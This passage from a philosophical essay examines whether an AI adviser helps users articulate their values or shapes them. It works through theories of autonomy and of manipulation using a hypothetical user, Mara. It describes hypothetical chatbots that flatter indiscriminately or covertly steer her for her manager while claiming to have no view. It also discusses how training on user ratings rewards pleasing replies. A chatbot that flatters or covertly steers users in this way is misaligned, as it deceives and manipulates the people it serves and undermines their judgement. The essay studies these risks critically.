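Lang's solution is *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. The adviser expects a value to persist unless something has changed, and asks for an explanation when the user disowns it. The user only has to defend the claim that the new value is now theirs, not the value itself. The more abrupt, significant and poorly motivated the change, the more explanation the adviser expects. The adviser normally supports the outlook the user has endorsed after deliberation, but not always. Huckleberry Finn, for example, believed it was wrong to help Jim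 escape from slavery but helped him anyway, and the outlook he acted on was the better one. If the conversation is inconclusive, the adviser doesn't change its models until it learns more.

Such an adviser would ask Mara what she was thinking when she turned down the earlier posts, whether she has risen to frightening challenges before, and what is different now. Lang thinks that feelings provide some evidence. A sense of having betrayed oneself suggests weakness of will, while feeling estranged from an old ambition suggests a real change. He also proposes that a user who says she has "never" held a value is probably pointing out an error in the model, while one who says she "no longer" holds it is reporting a change. He admits that this test works only if the user is truthful and knows herself well. It is less useful in Mara's case. When she says that craft "always did" come first, she implies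 that the adviser's record was never right. Under Lang's test, the adviser would simply correct the record, but her claim is the one that most needs checking.

Lang answers several objections, including the philosopher Matthieu Queloz's complaint that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Lang replies that this counts against advisers that dictate to people, whereas co-reasoning leaves the decision with the user. That seems right, although a prediction that Mara reads before deciding may still affect what she decides.

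Others worry that the adviser could help people with terrible values, such as a committed eugenicist, pursue them more effectively. Lang suggests excluding extreme views, as commercial chatbots already do. He also hopes that closer self-examination will weaken bad values, though he offers this as a conditional claim and gives no evidence for it. Another objection is that users would hear only their own opinions. Lang answers that a good adviser would often direct them to other people. For example, a man who aspires to be a more attentive father should end up spending more time with his family. Some also object that nobody's aspirations are a reliable guide to right and wrong. Lang replies that the adviser does not present them as one, and tells users only what they would tell themselves if they were more like the person they wish to be.

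The most serious objection is that the adviser may shape the values it is meant to track. Lang concedes that people often give machines too much authority, and that a false belief about oneself can become self-fulfilling once the person accepts it from an adviser. He recommends a restrained style by default, and points out that advertisers, friends and relatives influence people all the time. But the adviser, unlike Mara's relatives, keeps two models of her and chooses its words to move her from one to the other. Lang also grants that users could hardly foresee how a system fitted so closely to them would behave, which makes their consent less informed than it looks.

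### When the AI becomes co-author

Osler explains how this influence could work in an ordinary chat, without any model of an aspirational self. Someone tells a chatbot about an awkward conversation at work, and it replies that they were brave. They may not have seen it that way before, but now they have a way to judge what happened and the beginning of a story about the kind of person they are. Friends do this too, but a friend has usually watched the person for years and can object. Osler's sister, for example, would accept a story in which Osler was a bossy older sister but would doubt one in which she was quiet.

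Osler thinks a chatbot can end up with too much authority over the story or too little. She borrows the term *narrative deference* from Eleanor Byrne for cases in which one person lets another decide what an important experience meant. People may defer to a chatbot because it seems as attentive as a companion and as impartial as a machine. Osler doubts that it is impartial, because it learned from text that contains society's prejudices about which lives are normal. If ambition appears in that text as the natural thing to want from a career, Mara's refusals may look like a problem she has to explain.

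At the other extreme, users can lead a chatbot into confirming whatever story they prefer. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor in 2021 after he set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his companion chatbot reassured him about his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed psychosis, so his case is weak evidence of how often this happens to other people, but it does show that a chatbot won't necessarily challenge a user's story. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) argues that training for engagement has led chatbots to use familiar plots, in which they cast themselves and the user in roles and keep both in them. Once Mara's session has become the story of a woman who discovers her true calling, a reply such as "actually, I'm not sure" would not fit the plot.

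In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) describe the self as something people keep forming through their dealings with others and the world, so that preferences emerge from this process and aren't fixed at its start. They argue that generative AI increasingly *intercepts* a person's initiatives by predicting what she is about to do or want and supplying it first. An assistant that drafts Mara's answer to the promotion offer before she has thought about it may save her an hour, but she might have found out what she wanted by struggling with the first sentence.

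Schiller and colleagues foresee two outcomes, which resemble Lang's two policies. A system might learn a person's existing preferences and keep feeding them, making it harder for her to notice that she wants something else. Or it might exploit changes in her preferences by constantly trying new ways to hold her attention. They suspect that a mixture of the two could be the most profitable. Their paper is a philosophical argument about where the technology may lead and reports no experiment. Still, it identifies a problem that co-reasoning doesn't remove. If articulating a value partly makes it, then it matters who tries first, so even a scrupulous adviser can speak too soon.

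### Whether an articulation can be wrong

If putting a value into words helps to make it, a critic can ask how any wording could be wrong. Whatever Mara said about her values would become true because she had said it, and an articulate AI could give her almost any values.

Taylor has one answer that doesn't depend on Mara's past. As Meijer quotes him, the standards people use in strong evaluation are "not rendered valid by our own desires, inclinations, or choices". Mara could describe her love of prestige perfectly and still be wrong about what prestige is worth. But this answer will satisfy only those who believe in independent standards, and Sharon Street, for example, does not. It also addresses whether the value is good, while the critic asked whether it is Mara's.

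The more relevant reply is that her earlier conduct, feelings and commitments limit which wordings fit. We can test this by supposing that she has had both conversations and that we can use everything she said in either.

| Possible wording | Two refused promotions | Immediate no to shameful work | Remembered fear of failing | Sting at the colleague's promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A title matters more to me than the work" | Fits only if fear held her back | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
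| "Good craft and close ties come first" | Fits | Fits | Leaves it unexplained | Fits if she hates to see poor work rewarded |
| "I want to advance through work I respect, and I was afraid" | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| "What I want is adventure" | Little connection | Little connection | Little connection | Little connection |

The limits rule out some wordings, so the claim that no articulation can be wrong is false. Mara can't truthfully say that a title matters more to her than the work, and nothing she has reported supports a longing for adventure. But the two middle wordings both remain possible, and they put different things first. The one about fear accounts for more of what she said, but she might reply that the fear was slight and that she would have refused anyway. Her other commitments could help decide between them. If she has kept every Thursday evening free for the same friends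 for six years, a wording that leaves them out looks incomplete.

The reply is weaker than the table suggests, because the wording can affect the evidence. She refused twice whatever wording she accepts, but her feelings at the time are less fixed, and once she accepts that she was afraid, she may remember more fear than there was. Taylor's own view implies this, since he held that a mistaken articulation alters the feelings it misdescribes. A wording can therefore seem to fit better after she adopts it, whether or not it was right. Something she wrote to a friend the week she refused would be a better check than anything she recalls during the session.

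Her later behavior is even weaker evidence of what she valued before. If she believes she has always loved craft and spends the next year on it, she will have a year's record of loving it. The value may well be hers by then, but that won't show that she had it before the conversation.

The critic can still argue, more narrowly, that Mara's past rules out many wordings of her values but doesn't show whether craft or advancement comes first, so an AI that proposes only one of them may settle the ranking for her. A defender of the articulation view can accept this, because on that view reflection creates the ranking. Mara could then say that she has now decided to put craft first, but she mistakes that decision for a memory when she says that craft "always did" come first.

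## What makes a changed value a person's own

Putting craft first could be Mara's own value even if she adopted it only that afternoon. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what makes a value a person's own, mostly under the heading of *autonomy*, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes competency conditions, such as rational thought and self-control, from authenticity conditions, which concern whether the desires and values a person acts on are her own. Mara is competent by any reasonable standard, so the question is whether this one value is authentic, not whether she is autonomous in general. A smoker who can't stop may govern herself well in everything except smoking, and Mara could likewise be autonomous in general even if she acquired one of her values in the wrong way.

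To compare the rival tests, suppose the craft version of Mara's session could have gone three ways. In the *open* variant, the AI asks about the refusals, offers hard cases that favour each side, and keeps the same tone whatever she answers. In the *flattery* variant, it praises everything she says. When she happens to mention craft early on, it calls this remarkably perceptive, and she says more about it. It would have praised talk of ambition just as warmly. In the *covert* variant, her new manager wants to keep her in her present job and has instructed the firm's wellbeing chatbot to persuade her to stay. The chatbot presents only cases in which promotion looks bad and tells her it has no view. In every variant, Mara ends up ranking craft and close ties first, and she approves of that ranking without reservation.

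### Approving of what one wants

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt compared drug addicts who have the same craving but different attitudes to it. An unwilling addict hates the craving and wants not to act on it. A willing addict is content with it and would try to get it back if it faded. Frankfurt explained the difference with *higher-order desires*, which are desires about other desires. The unwilling addict acts on his craving despite a higher-order desire not to, while the willing addict's higher-order desire is consistent with his craving.

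Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers soon turned his idea into a theory of autonomy. On that theory, a value is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. So Mara's shame at poor work could be her own, even though a teacher instilled it, if she now endorses it on reflection.

Christman's 1988 survey of these theories, *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, points out that "identifying" with a desire can mean two things. If it means admitting that one has the desire, people can identify with any of their compulsions. If it means approving of the desire, nobody can have an authentic trait they dislike, and an autonomous person would have to be perfect in her own eyes. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister uses cases of "authentic alienation" to argue that endorsement takes two distinct forms, both of which contribute to autonomy. The problem of disliked traits is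 less serious for values than for desires. Mara's fear of failing may be hers although she disapproves of it, but she can hardly value craft without thinking well of it.

Upbringing is a bigger problem. Christman describes a woman whose education and conditioning lead her to see the life of a subservient housewife as her true calling. She wants that life and approves of wanting it, so she passes the test, even though her values seem to come from the people who raised her. In Marilyn Friedman's variation, the woman hates washing dishes but makes herself do it on principle. The theory seems to identify her with the principle, although her resentment may be more authentic.

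Gary Watson objected that higher-order desires are only more desires, and that being higher gives them no authority over the rest. If a second-order desire needs the approval of a third, the series never ends, and if the person simply stops somewhere, her choice of where to stop looks arbitrary. His alternative, in *Free Agency* (Watson 1975), draws on Plato to distinguish valuing from desiring. To value something is to judge it good, and that judgement is itself a source of motivation. A person can desire something without valuing it, as when a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face but sees nothing good in doing so. The distinction depends on where a desire comes from rather than on what it is a desire for, since the same wish to eat can come from hunger or from a belief that food is good for one.

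On Watson's account, Mara's ranking is hers if she judges that careful work deserves to come first, but not if she merely enjoys the AI's praise when she says so. Watson's test improves on Frankfurt's because it explains why some of her attitudes have more authority than others. But parents can instil judgements about what is good as easily as desires, so the subservient housewife passes Watson's test too.

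Frankfurt answered the charge of arbitrariness by describing a *decisive* commitment, which a person makes when she has no reservations and believes that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. She stops there because she sees no reason to go on. Christman replies that a hypnotist could produce a commitment just as decisive by implanting a desire in someone, together with an instruction to keep identifying with it even after she learns about the hypnosis.

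Frankfurt accepted this kind of consequence. *Moral Responsibility* (Mele, 2025) quotes him as saying of someone who is wholeheartedly behind a desire that "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt was discussing moral responsibility, and he added that the desire must fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's mind. His position is consistent, but it treats all three variants of Mara's session alike, because she finishes each in the same state of mind.

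### Keeping the endorsement independent

Gerald Dworkin kept the requirement of endorsement and added a condition on how it comes about, which he called *procedural independence*. In his 1981 formula, people are autonomous if they identify with their desires, goals and values, and no influence has made that identification alien to them. Applying this condition requires separating influences that subvert people's ability to reflect from those that improve it.

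The condition fits the obvious cases. A hypnotist and a good teacher both change what people approve of, but the teacher leaves them better able to question the result. The condition also doesn't restrict what people can value. A nun who has promised obedience can meet it if she came to approve of that life in the right way.

But most influences, such as praise, advertising or a religious schooling, are less clear-cut than hypnosis or good teaching, and Dworkin's formula doesn't classify them. Critics suspect that any way of classifying them would be circular. If an influence counts as subverting reflection whenever it leaves people with values that aren't their own, the condition assumes the idea of ownership it is meant to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* treats this as a significant challenge to every account of this kind. Irving Thalberg added that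 if an endorsement must also be autonomous, it needs a further endorsement, which leads back to Watson's endless series.

Dworkin's defenders can avoid the circularity by describing bad influences without mentioning ownership, for example as concealing relevant facts, exhausting someone, or making her afraid to raise objections. Such a list is useful but probably never complete. Pérez de Calleja (2019) argues in *Autonomy and Indoctrination* that the main theories overlook a subtle kind of indoctrination, and that explaining it requires a condition on a person's emotional state and on whom she depends on emotionally. This is relevant to the flattery variant, because if Mara still needs approval as badly as she did in childhood, she might argue carefully and well for whichever value earns it.

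Dworkin later dropped the explicit requirement of identification. On his revised account, a person must, among other things, be able to ask whether she identifies with her desires. Mara can do this in all three variants, so the revised test is easier to pass but less useful for distinguishing between them.

The open variant satisfies the original formula, but the covert variant doesn't, because the chatbot hid its purpose and held back the cases that might have changed her mind. The flattery variant is hard to classify because indiscriminate praise doesn't hide any facts about the job, but it gives her no reason to look for weaknesses in what she has just said.

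### Looking at the value's history

In 1991, John Christman proposed a test of autonomy based on the history of a desire. As Mele (1993) describes it in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational. Someone brainwashed by captors usually fails the test, because she would have resisted if she had seen what they were doing.

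The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* mentions a difficulty for this test: people can approve of a desire but not of how somebody forced it on them. Suppose a father locked his daughter in with the piano every afternoon. She would have resisted if she could, but at forty she loves playing, and few people would deny that this love is hers.

Christman's later version applies the test to the value itself. The person reflects critically on the value over time, knowing how it arose. The value fails if she then feels alienated from it and can't accept it as part of her life story. The pianist's value passes, but the cause that Carlsmith's Betty took up to impress a friend does not.

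This question is easy to put to Mara in the covert variant, once a colleague tells her about the manager's instructions. If she says she no longer trusts anything she concluded that day, the ranking isn't hers. If she thinks it over for a week and says the manager acted selfishly but happened to be right about her, the ranking is hers. Christman's test leaves the judgment to Mara, which is attractive in a theory of self-government. It also allows a badly acquired value to become her own later.

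The test works only if Mara's reaction is trustworthy. The hypnotist in Christman's example could make sure that his victim felt no alienation on learning the truth. Christman therefore requires that no distorting factors affect the later reflection, which brings back the problem of listing those factors. But the problem is smaller here than it was for Dworkin, because Mara can choose when and with whom to think about her values, even though she can't choose the conditions in which she acquired them.

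The best-known case in this debate comes from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann and Beth are gifted philosophers. Ann works extremely hard, has thought about how she lives, and values her work above everything else. Beth likes philosophy but also cares about other things. Their dean wants Beth to produce as much as Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly remove Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth wakes up devoted to her work, and when she reflects on her new values, she endorses them as fully as Ann endorses hers.

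Frankfurt's test can't distinguish the two women, because their present attitudes are alike in every relevant way. Mele thinks Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not, so he concludes that how a person came to hold her values matters. Ann used her ability to assess and revise her values, while the brainwashers bypassed Beth's. Beth is also a hard case for Christman. If someone told her what the dean had done, she might be grateful, since she now believes that nothing is as worthwhile as philosophy.

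Mele's recent version of the condition is narrower than the story suggests. In his 2025 paper on moral responsibility, he describes someone who was responsible for long-standing values that kept him from even wanting to act in a certain way. Manipulators suddenly and radically change those values without his consent, making the act attractive to him. His new values leave him unable to do otherwise, or able to do so only because of other implanted values. According to Mele, this person doesn't act freely and isn't responsible for the act. In one example, a woman who became kind through hard work is given a ruthless killer's values overnight.

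Mele's condition rules out a certain kind of past but doesn't require a person to have a past. He worded it this way because of Athena, an imaginary being created by magic as an adult with beliefs and values already in place. He isn't sure such a being is possible, but if she is, and she can shed any of her values at will, he sees no reason to deny that they are her own from the start.

None of Mara's three sessions meets Mele's description. She already cared about doing good work, and nobody erased her values in forty minutes. This doesn't show that the covertly steered value is hers, because Mele describes only one way someone can fail to be responsible. His idea of bypassing a person's capacities is more helpful, but it fits her case only partly, because the chatbot let her use her judgement while limiting what it gave her to judge.

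### Responding to reasons, and standing on equal terms

Another group of theories focuses on whether a person can recognise good reasons and act on them. Susan Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) describes JoJo, a dictator's son who grows up admiring his father, becomes just as cruel, and fully endorses his own cruelty. Wolf argues that JoJo isn't responsible for his actions because he isn't sane. By sanity she means roughly the ability to see the world as it is, including the difference between right and wrong. Her condition is also a reply to worries like Strawson's regress, because a sane person can notice and correct faults in values she didn't choose.

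Wolf relied on what she took to be most people's reaction to JoJo. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, report that experiments on people's actual reactions don't seem to support her. The Stanford encyclopedia's entry on personal autonomy raises a different objection, using Shakespeare's Othello as an example. He is disastrously wrong about his reasons for killing Desdemona, and he may be too jealous to respond to better ones, but he is still the author of what he does. Wolf's condition seems better suited to deciding whether a person is to blame than whether his values are his own, and JoJo's cruelty could be dreadful and still be entirely his own.

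Some philosophers therefore require only that a person be able to assess her motives in the light of her other beliefs and desires, and change them accordingly, even if she is wrong about what is good. Mara has this ability in all three variants, but they differ in how much opportunity the conversation gave her to use it. The open session could have ended differently if she had answered the hard cases differently. The flattering session would have confirmed whatever she said first, and the covert session used only cases that pointed towards craft.

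*Substantive* theories of autonomy also restrict what a person may value or the position she may be in. Marina Oshana, Paul Benson and Natalie Stoljar have defended such theories, some of which philosophers call *relational* because they make autonomy depend partly on a person's relations with others. On these theories, the subservient housewife isn't autonomous if others have too much power over how she forms her plans, however carefully she reflected before accepting their authority. This resolves a case that was a problem for Frankfurt's theory. But it also means that no one can autonomously choose a life of obedience, and the nun might reasonably complain that philosophers have built their own ideals into the definition of autonomy.

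Fabian Freyenhagen has replied that a weaker requirement could rest on values that all reasonable people might accept. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, doubts that such requirements are needed, because real victims of this sort of oppression may not meet the procedural conditions. He also mentions Joel Anderson's idea of "scaffolding", the social and material support, including technology, that people need to govern themselves. A relational theorist can therefore welcome help from an AI. The covert session would worry her because Mara's manager controls both Mara's job and the chatbot Mara confides in.

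### Values that adapted to what was available

Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences makes it easier to doubt a person's original values. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes comes to think they are sour. Elster contrasts this with *character planning*, in which a person also fits her desires to her options, but does so deliberately. Christman adds that even a deliberate change can fail to be her own if someone else forced the strategy on her.

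*Autonomy Agency and Responsibility* describes a case similar to Mara's. An employer values one employee's talents so much that he promotes similarly qualified colleagues to management and keeps her in her current job. She comes to think management isn't attractive anyway, because it would mean long hours and working with strangers. Her preference conflicts with her autonomy because she formed it in response to her limited opportunities.

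Although Mara's employer offered her a promotion, the post may have seemed out of reach if she was convinced she would fail as a manager, and "craft matters more to me" could be sour grapes. Elster's idea also applies to her earlier ambition. As a child, she needed her parents' approval and could get it only through achievement. If she once loved making things and stopped caring about them because nobody noticed, her ambition was the adaptation. In that case, a conversation that revived her love of craft would undo a change she never chose.

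Mara needs evidence about her past to apply this test. Many children lose interest in making things for reasons unrelated to their parents, and many ambitious adults had parents who praised everything they did. Mara can use Elster's distinction to look for an option that closed and a desire that faded soon afterwards without her deciding to give it up.

### The verdicts

The table gives each test's verdict on Mara's new ranking in the three variants and on the ambition she started with. The verdict is conditional where the story doesn't specify a relevant detail.

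| Test | Open questions | Flattery | Covert steering | Earlier ambition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She endorses it (Frankfurt) | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers while she stood behind it |
| She judges it good (Watson) | Hers | Hers, unless she only enjoys the praise | Hers | Hers, unless she only craved approval |
| Her endorsement is independent (Dworkin, 1981) | Hers | Doubtful | Not hers | Doubtful |
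| She wouldn't feel alienated on learning its history (Christman) | Hers | Depends on her reaction | Depends on her reaction | Depends on her reaction |
| Nobody suddenly implanted it (Mele) | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| She can tell right from wrong (Wolf) | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| She isn't under others' control (substantive theories) | Hers | Hers, unless she comes to depend on the AI | Not hers | Doubtful if she still depends on her parents |
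| It isn't an unchosen adaptation (Elster) | Hers, unless fear put promotion out of reach | Same as for open questions | Same as for open questions | Not hers if she gave up what went unpraised |

Frankfurt's, Watson's and Wolf's tests depend only on what Mara is like when the conversation ends. If she sincerely judges craft to be good, she is the same person with the same abilities in every variant, so these tests give the same result for each. Dworkin's and Christman's tests can give different results because they also depend on how she reached that judgment.

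Dworkin and Christman differ most over covert steering. For Dworkin, the chatbot's concealment means the ranking isn't Mara's, whatever she thinks of it later. Christman gives the concealment a lot of weight, but thinks Mara can still make the ranking her own once she knows about it. His answer seems better for a value she will live with for years, since it would be odd if the chatbot's dishonesty in one session meant the ranking could never become hers. Dworkin's answer is better for the evening after the session, when she hasn't found out and endorses the ranking only because she is missing information.

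The theories are least definite about flattery. The AI made her first remark feel like an insight, but it didn't choose craft for her or hide anything about the promotion. Whether that is enough to subvert her reflection depends on how strongly praise affects her, which none of these theories can establish. Elster's test depends even less on what the AI did. If fear made the senior post seem out of reach, her love of craft is suspect even after the open session, unless the questions revealed that fear.

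### Why later approval is not enough

The hypnotist and the dean both threaten the idea that approval by itself makes a value one's own. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a value is a person's own whenever she approves of it on reflection.
2. Some influence could give her both a value and her approval of it.
3. That influence would then make the value her own, however it worked.
4. But Beth's new values are not her own, although she approves of them.
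5. So approval on reflection is not enough.

Wanting to have a value doesn't show that the value is a person's own, because indoctrination can produce higher-order desires like this too. Hyun (1999) makes this point in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* and argues that authentic values need a causal history free of indoctrination and similar influences.

Frankfurt can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the fourth step, but then his theory implies that a manipulator could make victims more autonomous by being more thorough, which is hard to believe. Suppose the dean's brainwashers do a poor job, and Beth wakes up with a new devotion to work that her old values resist. Frankfurt can say that this devotion isn't fully hers. But if the brainwashers come back the next night and remove the resistance, he has to say that the devotion has become hers.

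Approval may still be necessary, because it would be strange to insist that the value of craft was Mara's if she had reflected carefully and rejected it. But the approval has to come about in an acceptable way. An imaginary case is enough for the second step of the argument, because that step concerns what makes a value someone's own. How much we can infer from Mara's own approval is a factual question, which depends on how easily conversations like hers can make people approve of either ranking.

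### Applying the same tests to the old value

Dworkin's condition applies to Mara's ambition as much as to her love of craft. A friend who distrusts chatbots might overlook this, applying the condition strictly to the love of craft and exempting the ambition because it came first. But her parents' praise went on for years and began before she could question it. If indiscriminate praise from an AI casts doubt on her new ranking, their selective praise casts at least as much doubt on the old one.

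The friend could answer that children have to get their first values from somebody. The Stanford encyclopedia's article on autonomy in moral philosophy partly supports him. It distinguishes ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody achieves, from basic autonomy, which most adults must have if we are to use the concept as we usually do in morality and law. By the basic standard, Mara's ambition can reasonably count as her own if she had a real chance to reconsider it as an adult and kept it. Her love of craft should then count too if she gets a real chance to reconsider it after the session and keeps it.

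Mele's condition is an exception because it favours some older values, those that are long-standing and for which a person is responsible. His strongest cases involve people who worked to acquire such values, as the kind woman did before she lost hers. The condition protects Mara's ambition in a similar way only if she helped to shape it, for example by trying other kinds of work and choosing this one.

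Philosophers also disagree about how much a child's starting point matters. Michael McKenna thinks young children get their first values by luck, so how they acquired them doesn't affect whether they are responsible when they first act on them. Mele disagrees, at least about sudden changes. He imagines Mickey, a kind little boy whom manipulators turn into a rascal overnight, and thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey for being unkind the next morning. Mickey had already learned a little from the consequences of his actions, so he had some control over what he was like. Ordinary upbringing is slower and gives a child more chance to push back, which is a reason to judge Mara's parents less harshly than Mickey's manipulators.

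Even so, if Mara learns about her manager's instructions, she has good reason to stop relying on the ranking she reached with the chatbot, but not to go back to her earlier one without examining it too.

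## What separates honest challenge from manipulation

The wellbeing chatbot that hid its purpose from Mara treated her badly, even if the ranking she reached with it turns out to be her own. Judging the conversation is therefore separate from judging the value she reached, and requires an account of what the chatbot did wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) begins with an example. Tonya plans to do one thing, Irving wants her to do another, and his arguments have failed. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Each of these could count as manipulation, although they have little obvious in common. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion and coercion, but some influences, such as dressing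 up for a date, seem to be none of the three. Irving's tactics are much milder than the overnight brainwashing in Mele's examples, and an AI chatting with Mara for forty minutes could at most use tactics like his.

### Influence that goes unnoticed

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. For example, patients seem more willing to have an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. A surgeon who picks the first wording to get a yes is exploiting a weakness that the patient probably won't notice. On this account, manipulation threatens self-government because people can't critically examine an influence they don't know about.

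The main objection is that a lot of manipulation happens in full view. People who are being guilt-tripped or constantly nagged usually know it. Some defenders answer that the manipulator's *intention* has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding anything. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, defend the requirement by reclassifying such cases. On their view, people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Neither label seems to fit the teenager's parents, who have other acceptable options and give in because they are tired.

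It is also unclear what a user would have to be unaware of for a chatbot's influence to count as covert. Mara knows that she is talking to an AI and that it is questioning her values. She doesn't know how it picks its questions or what its developer rewarded in training. Carroll and colleagues list several kinds of ignorance like these and doubt that anyone can say which of them matter without knowing the context. If not understanding the system is enough, almost every conversation with a chatbot involves covert influence, including the good ones.

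A remark by Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests a narrower test. He describes influence that works "only because the person is unaware" of how it works. Mara could find out how the AI chose its hard cases and then reconsider them. If they still persuade her, their influence didn't depend on her not knowing how the AI chose them.

### Bypassing reason or misusing it

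Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as people imagine, because a hidden "Drink Coke" message would make viewers thirsty for Coke without giving them anything to consider. But if manipulation has to bypass reason that completely, none of Irving's tactics counts as manipulation, since Tonya still thinks about what to do.

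Defining manipulation as any influence that isn't rational would cover too much. A graphic picture of a diseased lung may tell smokers nothing new, and asking a child how she would like it if someone hit her appeals to feeling more than to fact. Few people would call either manipulative. Some appeals to emotion may be rational, but we would still have to say which ones, and that is almost the question the definition was supposed to answer.

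Massimo Renzo (2025) proposes a more promising version. He thinks manipulators *use* their targets' reason. They deliberately interfere with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons she has, so that she either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for a wrong reason. This fits the wellbeing chatbot well, because Mara weighed the cases it gave her competently and her manager was counting on her to do so.

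Renzo's account needs a standard for which reasons a person has, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophers use several. This is a bigger problem when the conversation is about values. A challenge that leads Mara away from advancement may look like interference if her reasons depend on what she values now, but like help if they depend on what she would value after good reflection. Someone who disagrees with the AI about what matters to Mara will therefore tend to disagree about whether it manipulated her. The problem is smaller for facts about the job, which Mara has reason to get right on either standard.

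### Faulty beliefs, feelings and attention

Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if a person gives too much of it to something that matters less for her choice. Iago manipulates Othello in all these ways, leaving him with false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and a jealousy that nothing he has seen justifies.

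Noggle's account includes attention, so it can explain how someone can manipulate without lying. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane and tells him about real, recent crashes. The friend believes nothing false about the crashes, but he now thinks about them far more than the risk warrants.

Philosophers disagree about who decides what counts as a fault. In Noggle's original version, the influencer's own standards decide. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls this version the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept. By the influencer's standards, a friend who sincerely believes that management would make Mara miserable isn't manipulating her when he says so, even if he is wrong. But neither is a fanatic who frightens people with dangers he believes in. Other philosophers prefer an objective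 standard, which would count the fanatic's scare stories as manipulation if the fear is out of proportion to the actual danger.

Charm, nagging and emotional blackmail are a problem for both versions, because the target may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings. The parent who buys the phone may correctly judge that buying it is the only way to get some peace. Noggle (2025) now answers that this sort of pressure also induces a mistake, because it leads people to act against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen, who published a book on manipulation the same year, has questioned whether pressure works that way.

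### Indifference to giving good reasons

Michael Klenk (2022) argues that manipulators choose how to influence people without regard for whether the method reveals any reasons to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. They needn't hide anything or want to mislead anyone. A salesman who will mention fuel economy, loneliness or the customer's late father, whichever works, is manipulating the customer even if what he says about fuel economy is true. Claudia Mills (1995) made a related point when she wrote that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers".

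The account explains why someone might object to a conversation in which every statement was accurate, but it may cover too much. People who dress up for an interview aren't usually trying to reveal reasons for hiring them, and it would be harsh to accuse them all of manipulation. Klenk's defenders could say that employers expect smart clothes and discount them. That seems fair, but it means that indifference matters only when the other person relies on the influencer to care. Mara relies on the AI in this way when she asks it to help her think.

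### Systems whose intentions are in doubt

Most of these accounts describe a manipulator who has intentions, and it is controversial whether a chatbot has any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention longest. It could easily select features that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

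We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and deny that algorithms manipulate. Many people will dislike both options. Some philosophers compromise by saying that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is only "manipulation-like". Marcia Baron weakens the requirement even for people. She thinks it is enough to aim to get someone to do what one wants while being reckless about how, and that manipulators may not realise they have this aim.

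Carroll and colleagues divide the problem into four parts that researchers could try to measure separately: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An AI has an *incentive* to change something about a person if doing so would increase its reward in training. Suppose that a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings. The incentive then runs along a chain:

chatbot's reply → how Mara feels about herself → her rating → the chatbot's reward

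A chatbot's replies affect Mara's feelings, which in turn affect the reward it receives in training. Training can therefore favour replies that please her, whether or not they help her think. But a chatbot may never learn to exploit that incentive. It can also pick up manipulative habits without that incentive, by imitating manipulative people in the text it learned from.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system has *intent* if its behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning about how to achieve some objective. They take no position on whether it has a mind. One definition they discuss, from Hal Ashton, requires that the system could have done something else, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A chatbot that praised Mara could have said something else and can read her next message. But it is hard to establish whether it foresaw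 her reaction, because researchers can't simply look up what a language model expects.

Researchers can look for signs of planning in a chatbot's behaviour. If it changes its methods in whatever way preserves its influence over someone, planning is a plausible explanation. Researchers could test the same chatbot on two versions of Mara, one who enjoys praise and one who distrusts it. If the chatbot flatters the first, reasons with the second and leads both to value craft, it seems to be aiming at that result. Its flattery looks more like habit if it flatters both and fails with the second.

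Measuring *covertness* is no easier. Users may misunderstand the system, and asking them whether it steered them can prompt them to say yes. To measure *harm*, researchers need to know how the person would have fared without the influence. People's values change anyway, so a person's original values are a poor baseline, and estimating how they would have changed on their own involves judgements about which changes are good.

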